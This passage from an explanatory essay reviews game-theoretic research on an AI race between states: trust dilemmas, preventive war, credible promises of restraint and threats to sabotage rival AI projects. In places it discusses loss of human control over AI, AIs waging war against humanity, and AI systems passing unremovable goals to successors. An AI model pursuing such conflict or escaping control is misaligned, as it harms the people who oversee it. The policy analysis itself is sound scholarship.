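All these models depend on how much better it is to come first than second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would let one state dominate another. To do so, a state might need AI at level 30 on some scale while its rival was still at level 15, and a rival that could steal the leader's models would rarely fall that far behind. In the RAND example, cutting the difference between first and second place from 80 to 40 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma even at a cost of 10.

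This argument does not fit easily with Katzke and Futerman's. If the prize is small, a rival has less reason to start a war over it. But governments act on what they believe, so they could still go to war over a prize that both sides overestimated. And if superintelligence proved decisive, the dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* would apply in full. The two arguments are therefore best read as answers to different versions of the case for racing.

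It is also unclear whether China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, citing modest government investment in the most advanced systems and the many models that companies released openly. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. An American Enterprise Institute critic of a moratorium pointed instead to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. Alibaba's plans are only indirect evidence of the Chinese government's ambitions.

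The answer matters most in a trust dilemma, where the United States, by racing to beat China, could cause China to race.

### What governments believe

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. They cite open letters from researchers and several polls of Americans. In a 2023 poll, 61 per cent said AI poses risks to humanity. In another, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

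A poll of citizens is weak evidence of what a government believes, and these polls contain nothing about China. The paper also lists government actions, such as the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and the founding of AI safety institutes, but these date from 2023 and 2024, before the present American administration. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement of September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects similar remarks from both parties, including from Republican senator Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell. Politicians who say such things in public may still worry about catastrophe in private.

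One worried government would not be enough to bring about a pause. If the United States put C at 4 and China put it at 1, then in the example with two evenly matched states, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would do better to race in response. States also don't decide as one person would. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American president faces an election every four years, which may favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. In the RAND model, governments also direct their companies, but real governments may be unable to do this quickly.

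Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, two of the seven people who wrote *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and ran one of the polls. Dung is an author of that paper and of both *Against racing to AGI* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, so the three papers are not independent assessments. Anyone can check the algebra, but choosing a 15 per cent risk and interpreting the polls require judgement.

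### The best case for a prisoner's dilemma

In the models above, racing alone is no safer, or hardly safer, than racing against a rival. But a state whose rival had stopped could keep a modest lead and spend the rest of its time on safety. Suppose that racing alone had a 5 per cent risk of disaster and a close race had a 40 per cent risk. Winning is worth 1 and disaster −9, as before, but losing is now worth −5, because the government is terrified of being dominated by its rival. Racing alone is then worth 0.5, a mutual pause 0, a mutual race −4.8 and pausing alone −5.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though a race would be very dangerous. If losing were worth only −1, the same risks would produce a game of chicken, because pausing alone would be worth −1.4 and a mutual race −3.6.

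A government may well have such fears. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the threat of a stronger opponent is immediate, while the danger of misaligned AI lies in the future. Leaders may also have personal reasons to race. One commenter on the LessWrong post observed that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age.

The case is strongest in the last months before superintelligence, when a secret head start might decide the outcome before the other side noticed. David Tan likewise objects in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the RAND model describes only the choice before a race begins. The case is weaker years earlier, because a state that raced alone would have to build data centres that its rival could see. The rival could then resume its own work or threaten to attack, which would leave the racing state without a safe lead or time to be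 careful.

Katzke and Futerman expect that an agreement in a trust dilemma would need verification but little enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would need both verification and a penalty for cheating. In the RAND example with a cost of 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone, so a penalty worth more than 6 would remove the temptation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that few people have proposed a concrete penalty that would be strong enough.

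## Preventive war and promises of restraint

A state that expects its rival to win the race can also attack before the race ends. An attack made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later is called a preventive war. Katzke and Futerman's warning about such a war is based on a broader theory of why states fight.

### Why states fight when a deal would suit both

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states go to war at all. War is costly, so two states should both do better by agreeing in advance on roughly what they expect to get from fighting.

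Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is then worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. A prefers a division to war if A's share is above p − c<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers it if A's share is below p + c<sub>B</sub>, so both prefer any division between those two values. If p is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.1, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

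The range exists however strong A is. If A had an 80 per cent chance of winning, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, so A's strength would improve its terms without making war more likely. Fearon concludes that an explanation of war must show why a state could not get as much by negotiating, as well as why it might gain from fighting.

One explanation for war is private information. If A and B each believed they had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 0.6, and no division could satisfy both. Fearon argues that two fully rational governments would disagree in this way only if each knew something the other did not and had a reason not to share it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. The Japanese knew much more about both armies, but the Russians would not have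 believed them if they had simply claimed to be strong, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

Fearon admits that there is little evidence for this kind of reasoning about military strength. If it were common, leaders would often take a rival's firmness as a sign that the rival was stronger than they had thought, but he knows of no clear case. These disagreements may come more from honest mistakes about a complicated world than from secrets.

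A second explanation is that the stakes cannot be divided, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon doubts that this is often the real obstacle, because states can usually add money or other issues to the deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that even when the stakes are indivisible, the underlying problem is commitment. Two states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as in a war, and each would then expect 0.5 in the example instead of 0.4. But the loser could still go to war, and neither state can commit itself in advance to accept the result.

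That inability to commit, Fearon's remaining explanation, can cause war even if both sides know everything. Suppose A would win 65 per cent of the time if it attacked first but only 35 per cent if B did. Each state could then expect 0.55 from a surprise attack after the costs of war, and no division of the territory could give both that much. Both would still prefer peace to a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise, but neither could trust the other not to attack.

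Powell thinks theories of war relied too much on private information. In the usual models, a state that learned exactly what its opponent wanted would always concede it, because it would lose less by conceding than by fighting. But as Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims in 1939, it became less willing to satisfy them.

### When a rival is about to become stronger

Powell finds that several kinds of commitment problem arise from a power shift, which is a large and rapid change in what each side could win by force.

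Suppose the prize is worth 1 every year. If A and B fight now, each has an even chance of winning it for good, and the war destroys a fifth of its value, so fighting gives B 0.4 a year on average. If they don't fight now, A will be able to take everything from next year without a fight, leaving B with nothing. Both sides value a payment next year at 0.9 times the same payment now, so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

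Fighting now is therefore worth 4 to B. The most A can give B now is this year's whole prize, worth 1. A could promise to give B more later, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger, so B fights. The war leaves each side with 4, although an equal split forever would have given each 5.

A concession could work only if B cared much less about the future. With a discount factor of δ, fighting is worth 0.4/(1 − δ) to B, which is at most 1 only if δ is 0.6 or less.

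Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the power shift is larger than the amount the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, A can secure 4 by fighting now or 10 by waiting a year, and that 10 is worth 9 today. The shift is therefore 5, which is more than the 2 that the two sides save by not fighting.

A slower shift would give A time to compensate B. Suppose that what B could secure by fighting fell to zero in five equal yearly steps. A could offer B the whole prize in each of those five years. This offer would be worth 4.1 to B at the start, slightly more than war, and B would still prefer it to war as its position weakened. If the decline took four years, the same offer would be worth only 3.4 and B would fight.

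Fearon points out that the weakening state in this kind of war fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wished to promise not to use its new strength to press Austria in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

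The rising state also has a reason to limit its own strength or share it if that would prevent an attack. In earlier European balance-of-power politics, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. A country with a lead in AI might similarly share access to its systems, though it would give up some of what it had raced for.

### Applying the model to a decisive advantage

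A state whose rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage is in much the same position as B. The winner could take everything and keep it, and the shift could happen quickly if AI speeds up AI research. A smaller lead would be less dangerous. If B expected to keep a third of the prize each year after the shift, giving it all of this year's prize would be enough to prevent war, since this year's prize is worth 1 and the later shares are worth 3, for a total of 4.

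The result also depends on how much an attack would destroy. If a war would destroy nine-tenths of the prize instead of a fifth, B would gain only 0.05 a year by fighting, or 0.5 in total. A could then prevent the war by giving B half of the prize for one year. Nuclear weapons therefore make a preventive war much less attractive, unless the weaker government believes that losing the race would be about as bad as a nuclear war. An attack that destroyed a few data centres without starting a wider war would be more tempting.

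The model treats A's future demands as certain. In practice, a government would have to guess whether its rival would succeed and what the rival would do with its success. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could change what its rivals expect it to do with success. They define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as being able to do this but choosing not to. Promising restraint would be meant to protect the United States from a preventive war, which would badly harm it even if it won.

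### Four ways to pay for a promise

A promise alone is weak evidence of restraint, since a state that intended to dominate its rivals would also promise not to. Patell and Guest therefore consider promises backed by costs.

| Type of cost | When the state pays | If it keeps its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | It pays nothing | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
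| Sunk cost | Now | It has still paid | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | It still pays | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers what it paid | Leaving assets with a third party |

Their appendix tests these costs in a game. The state with the better AI is either restrained, so that trampling would gain it nothing, or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The state sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If it does not, the state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

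Suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive war, an aggressive state would gain 50 by trampling its rival, and the rival would lose 100 if trampled. A restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 70, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 50 later. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. Patell and Guest prove that, for this reason, the rival cannot tell from sunk costs or installment costs which kind of state it faces.

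This differs from the usual result for threats. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, found that leaders would not bluff in equilibrium with either sunk costs or tied hands. Patell and Guest argue that the results differ because a state with a decisive advantage can fight at almost no risk, so it has less to lose by pretending to be peaceful until it gains that advantage.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work, because the state loses something only if it tramples its rival. If that loss is at least 50, there is an equilibrium in which both kinds of state make the promise and keep it, and the rival does not attack. The rival still doesn't know which kind of state it faces, but this doesn't matter because both kinds would keep the promise. If the loss is less than 50, an aggressive state would break the promise, so no such equilibrium exists.

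The appendix also describes a case in which these two costs would reveal the state's type. The case requires an aggressive state to prefer war now to a decisive advantage it could not use, perhaps because it fears that its rival would catch up. With the numbers above, it also requires a penalty of at least 70. An aggressive state would then refuse to make the promise, and its refusal would lead to war.

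### Why the penalty may not be large enough

Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem", in which the penalty for breaking a promise has to deter a state that has become far stronger and richer than it is today. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments might no longer be able to punish the United States. A financial penalty that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

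One proposal is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips as a deposit in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could leave the deposit there indefinitely because it could still use the chips, so there would be no need to decide when to return them. But the deposit might still be too small, and a powerful enough country might take it back by force. The host could make that harder by destroying the chips as soon as it detected an attack.

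The other difficulty is that intentions can change. A new president may want different things, and so may the same president after gaining overwhelming power. Patell and Guest calculate that if a restrained state becomes aggressive with probability p, the rival holds back only if p is no more than its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. In the example, this limit is 20/100, or 20 per cent.

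This calculation makes promises look more fragile than the rest of the appendix implies. If the penalty is large enough to stop an aggressive state, it will also stop a restrained state that becomes aggressive in the same way. A change of intentions matters only if the new leaders would gain more than the penalty takes away, or if they can cancel the penalty. Both are plausible, so the penalty should be larger and harder to cancel, but neither makes it useless.

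### Removing the option to attack

A state could also try to make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The United States might build AI systems that cannot design certain weapons, or that refuse to help with an attack even when their operators order them to. The rival would then not have to worry about American intentions.

Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also need to know that the systems it could inspect were safe and that no others existed, which might require it to track much of the computing power in the United States. Even a system that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that people later turned into weapons, or help to build a successor without the same limits. Making each generation pass its limits on to the next could also make mistaken or malicious goals as hard to remove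 as the limits themselves.

A related proposal is to build restraint into the weapons themselves. In 1987, Eric Drexler proposed an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Its operator would have a reason to fake an attack, and the enemy would have a reason to hide a real one from its sensors. Patell and Guest think a simpler limit, such as a missile that shuts down over a certain country, might be easier to check. They also consider a mechanism that would automatically disable important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if the United States struck first. A false alarm could be disastrous for the United States.

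They accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to such drastic measures today. More modest steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. A president can sometimes limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress. Any of these steps could backfire by suggesting that the United States already expects to have a decisive weapon.

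Weak promises could still be useful if the rival is uncertain about whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then trample it. The rival's overall chance of being trampled is 12.5 per cent, below the 20 per cent at which it would attack in the example. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, that chance would be 50 per cent, and the United States would have to reduce it to 20 per cent through promises alone. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to promise credibly when the advantage is certain, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. Promises may also need to last only until the time when the rival expects to catch up.

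### How likely a preventive war is

Researchers disagree widely about this danger. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), at the high end of the estimates. They place Zachary Burdette and three co-authors, who argued in 2025 that AI probably would not cause the next big war, at the low end.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons both to expect a preventive war and to doubt that one would happen. One reason for doubt is that superintelligence does not yet exist, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction until it is too late to attack. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's project, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons, since both leading AI powers have them. Rendall and colleagues, drawing partly on a working paper by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also find it hard to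 imagine either country going to war over an activity that seemed harmless.

But governments have taken such risks before. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think that a state might do so again to avoid facing a rival with a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The danger is greater because Taiwan, which China claims, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

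Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* and other works raise the possibility that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon has since argued that countermeasures could prevent this, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right, B should not expect to lose everything, and the most dangerous version of the power-shift example would not apply. But B acts on its beliefs, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

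The difficulty of measuring AI capabilities could make war more likely. Inspectors can count missiles, but governments may reach very different conclusions about what an AI system can do. Two states could make incompatible estimates of their chances of winning, as Russia and Japan did before the war of 1904, or one could attack to prevent an advantage that its rival was never going to gain. Better information would help in both cases, but if it confirmed that the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, it would give the weaker state more reason to attack.

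A preventive war seems unlikely while governments doubt that superintelligence is near and expect their nuclear weapons to protect them. The danger would rise if both beliefs changed before the leading state could make a convincing promise of restraint. A low risk today is therefore only weak evidence that the risk would be low in the last months of a race.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes three dangers: a war might start, the United States might lose the race, and everyone might lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that these dangers undermine Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. The plan assumes that China would not attack during the race, that the United States could afterwards intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences, and that an American government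 would use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking China into a race. They also argue that leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but less likely to guard against losing control of it, which complicates any effort to warn governments.

### Conflict between people and AI

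In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems with different goals and roughly human-level power. People and AIs might disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure and no such war has ever happened. If AIs were improving quickly, people would have the same reason as B to attack early. Some compromises would themselves shift power, because letting AIs improve themselves would strengthen them and letting people switch them off would weaken them. A war might also be harder to limit than one between humans, who often rely on obvious boundaries such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because AIs may have no territory or civilians. Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, making AIs more similar to people and giving them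 a place in democratic institutions. The model applies only if AIs can act together well enough to fight or keep a bargain, and if neither side is so much stronger that it has no need to bargain. Goldstein argues that AIs could organize without a state, as rebels do in civil wars, but it is less clear who could make a promise on behalf of all AIs or all humanity.

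## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that fears a rival's lead in AI could attack only the rival's AI project, or threaten to, instead of starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy around this threat, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no major power would stand by while a rival turned its lead into permanent dominance. A state that tried this should therefore expect others to sabotage its AI project, and if every state expects this, none may try.

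Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading states are already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt. To make it more stable, they propose that states make clear how their responses would escalate, from spying and covert interference to physical attacks on data centres. States would also discuss which activities they could not accept, let each other verify what their data centres were doing, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

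The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

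### When a state would carry out the threat

A state making this threat observes its rival's project and warns the rival if it judges that the project has crossed a line. If the warning fails, the state sabotages the project and then faces any retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves.

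A state gains by carrying out the threat only if

qL > C + eW,

where q is the chance that the rival will achieve dominance if nobody stops it, L is what the state would then lose, C is the cost of the sabotage, e is the chance that sabotage leads to a wider war, and W is the cost of that war. The left-hand side is the expected loss from letting the rival continue.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that q is 60 per cent, L is 100, C is 5, e is 10 per cent and W is 200. On average, the state would lose 60 if it let the rival continue (0.6 × 100) and 25 if it sabotaged the project (5 + 0.1 × 200), so the rival should believe the threat. If e, the chance of war, were 30 per cent, the average loss from sabotage would be 65 and the threat would be a bluff.

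A state that is unsure whether its rival has crossed the line may attack a harmless project or leave a dangerous one alone. Suppose it cannot tell whether a new data centre is for recursion or for serving customers, and only recursion is dangerous. If it gives recursion a probability of b, its expected loss from waiting is 60b, which exceeds the loss of 25 from attacking when b is above 42 per cent. At 50 per cent it attacks, and half of such attacks hit a harmless project. It does nothing at 40 per cent, although four in ten such projects are real bids for dominance.

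A threat may fail to deter even if the state making it would carry it out. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a country loses much the same thing by halting its own AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well carry on and hope the rival doesn't act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat should apply only to especially risky methods, so that the country can still develop AI in other ways.

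Suppose a successful bid is worth 50 to the builder, a ruined project is worth 0, and slower development that the rival accepts is worth 20. The builder then holds back if a bid has more than a 60 per cent chance of ending in sabotage. If slower development were worth nothing, the builder would hold back only if sabotage were certain. The rival's promise to accept slower development therefore matters as much as its threat, as in Schelling's account of threats.

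### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A sudden advance could surprise a state, and Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers and that MAIM at least proposes ways to reduce them. That is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM causes the danger, but it doesn't settle whether the threat of sabotage would deter states.

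False alarms can weaken deterrence even if a state catches most real bids. Suppose 80 per cent of bids and 10 per cent of harmless projects trigger an alarm, and the state sabotages every project that triggers one. A successful bid is worth 50 to the builder, an undisturbed harmless project is worth 20, and a sabotaged project is worth nothing. The builder holds back because a bid is worth 10 on average (0.2 × 50) and a harmless project 18 (0.9 × 20). If 60 per cent of harmless projects triggered alarms, holding back would be worth only 8 (0.4 × 20), and the builder would make a bid even though its chance of escaping detection had not changed.

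*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium and so encourages miscalculation. The first claim is too strong, since every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. But the equilibrium in this example still involves mistaken attacks. If the builder always held back, every alarm would be false and the state would have no reason to attack. If the state never attacked, the builder would make a bid. If 10 per cent of harmless projects set off false alarms, the builder makes a bid 8 per cent of the time in equilibrium, and the state attacks after 79 per cent of alarms. An attack occurs about 12 per cent of the time, and more than half of the attacks hit a builder that had held back.

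Inspections would improve these odds by letting the state check again before it attacked. Covert sabotage, by contrast, could leave its victim overconfident. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might overestimate its own strength and enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

Secrecy also makes sabotage less effective as a warning. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM could match nuclear deterrence, partly because a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the risk of sabotage can deter a builder even if the builder could not identify the attacker. An untraceable attack is less likely to bring retaliation. But a builder that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary technical failure will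 not take it as a warning, which is what the early steps of the escalation are supposed to be.

### Where to draw the line

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if necessary. Their argument holds only if recursion is fast enough to give one state a decisive lead but slow enough for its rivals to notice and stop it. That is possible, but the range of speeds that meets both conditions may be narrow. In the numerical example, sabotage with only a 40 per cent chance of arriving in time would prevent an expected loss of 24, less than its cost of 25.

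The line may also be unclear. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents arguably already show the early stages of AI improving AI. Full automation is easy to define, but a company may approach it gradually by handing over one task at a time.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. The two sides could clarify a vague line by talking, and if talks failed, mild sabotage could signal that a builder had gone too far.

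A vague threat deters a builder only if the builder thinks it is probably near the line. Suppose a builder would gain 10 by letting AI do most of its research, but would lose 20 if this provoked an attack. If it sees a 25 per cent chance that the rival will object, it expects to gain 2.5 and goes ahead. It would hold back only if it put the chance above a third. If its 25 per cent estimate is right, then one time in four it provokes an attack that a clear line would have prevented. The drawback of a clear line is that the builder can safely do everything just short of it. The power grid is also an easier case, because a blackout is obvious to both sides.

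### Hardening, delay and speed

A builder might try to protect its project by dispersing or hardening it. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be difficult in the near term. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and most laboratories have lax security. Protecting everything would take time and money away from research and show a rival that the builder was determined to go ahead.

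*Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. In the example, if hardening raised the chance that an effective attack would lead to war from 10 to 40 per cent, the cost of attacking would rise from 25 to 85. Hardening could therefore deter an attack even if a missile could still destroy the data centre. A state that saw this coming would have a reason to attack before the work was finished, as in the power-shift model of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But better security also keeps out criminals and terrorists, so a rival may struggle to tell why a company is improving it.

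Data centres have already become wartime targets, and Zabelin's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* describes them as a new category of strategic infrastructure. Attacking one during a war is still a smaller escalation than attacking a nuclear power's data centre in peacetime.

Even successful sabotage would probably slow a rival's progress without stopping it permanently, as *Against racing to AGI* also argues. A delay alone is worth little. If the state values a loss next year at 0.9 times the same loss now, postponing an expected loss of 60 by one year saves it only 6, far less than the 25 it loses by carrying out the sabotage. Sabotage is therefore worthwhile only if the state uses the extra time, for example to catch up or negotiate an agreement.

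Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect mutual deterrence to slow both sides down, but fear of sabotage could make a builder hurry. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering and stopping a secret bid. A bid that takes a year has a 28 per cent chance of surviving, so it is worth 14 to the builder, less than the 20 from holding back. A rushed bid that takes four months has a 66 per cent chance and is worth 33. To deter the rushed bid, the rival would need a chance of about 20 per cent a month. Monitoring that deters a careful project may therefore lead the builder to rush and take less care.

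### Using the threat to uphold an agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) uses a similar threat to support a treaty. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends the plan and gives something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips and move existing ones into data centres that both can monitor. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, gives the group's estimate that the governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group acknowledges that its members' intuitions about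 secret projects differed and that it remains very uncertain.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, makes a more general argument in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). If a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in a few months with their much larger data centres. Anyone who greatly fears secret projects should therefore fear the present race even more. And if progress depends heavily on computing power, a small secret project will be slow.

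An open breach of the agreement could be more dangerous than a secret one, because the number of chips keeps growing while the agreement lasts. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Under the plan, each country can therefore destroy the other's new data centres. The chips stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code. The United States also builds its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, so that the rival could seize them without firing missiles at the owner's homeland. Kokotajlo calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls it a version of MAIM.

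Kokotajlo wants carrying out the threat to harm the threatening state enough that no state would do it in a quarrel over tariffs, but not so much that no state would ever do it. Suppose that building abroad cuts the expected loss from escalation in the earlier example from 20 to 5, but that a state that destroys its rival's data centres loses its own, worth 40, in return. The state then loses 50 by carrying out the threat, which is less than the 60 it expects to lose by letting the rival continue. A new president who thought the danger was only two-thirds as great would expect to lose only 40 by letting the rival continue, and so would not carry out the threat.

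Tom Davidson makes this objection in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood near a fire. He estimates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 under the plan and another 100-fold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes runaway progress about five times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that spent a few days deciding whether to act could be too late.

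Davidson also doubts that China would gain by acting. If the United States broke the agreement, it could copy its models elsewhere before it lost its data centres. Both countries would keep their older chips in protected storage, and most of those are American. If each country destroyed the other's data centres in 2040, China's computing power would therefore fall from about half of America's to a tenth. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and would expect to lose its own. By then these would make up most of both economies.

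One way to make the threat more credible, Davidson suggests, is to have highly reliable AI systems carry it out without human approval, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry. He would rather stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. That would leave less room for acceleration if the agreement failed. However, software is easier for secret projects to obtain, and Davidson accepts that relying on more computing power is probably the safer way to make AI more capable.

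The threat also does not settle what each side would get from the agreement. Alexander expects China to accept because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the same terms would repel Washington, while terms that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Each side would also have to believe that the terms would last. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no procedures for joint decisions. Without them, each government would have to judge for itself whether the other had broken the rules, which brings back the problem of the unclear line.

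Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He told 80,000 Hours that an American slowdown would slow China too, because so much Chinese progress comes from copying American work.

### States without a leading project

Middle powers are states with substantial economies or armed forces but no leading AI project. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) examines what they would do if AI progressed quickly and states failed to coordinate. In its model, access to AI overwhelmingly determines who prevails, and once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, so a middle power could not catch up. If companies based in the superpowers automated much of its economy, it would also come to depend on them and lose diplomatic leverage.

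Some middle powers can threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. The threat would weaken over the course of a race as the leaders stockpiled chips or learned to make the equipment themselves.

A few middle powers have nuclear weapons, but these are poorly suited to stopping AI development. A threat to use them against an invader is believable because everyone can recognize an invasion and the victim may have little left to lose. AI research advances in small steps, and few governments would start a nuclear war over one more training run. If a nuclear attack on a superpower's data centres led to all-out war 90 per cent of the time, and war still meant a loss of 200, the expected loss from attacking would be 180. That is more than the 100 the state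 would lose even if the superpower were certain to achieve dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Forethought advises middle powers to keep the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so that they have a stronger position when they negotiate over how a superpower's superintelligence will treat them. It also recommends building factories, robots and other physical infrastructure that advanced AI will need. However, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that even AI too weak to automate AI research could undermine nuclear deterrence, so nuclear leverage may not last.

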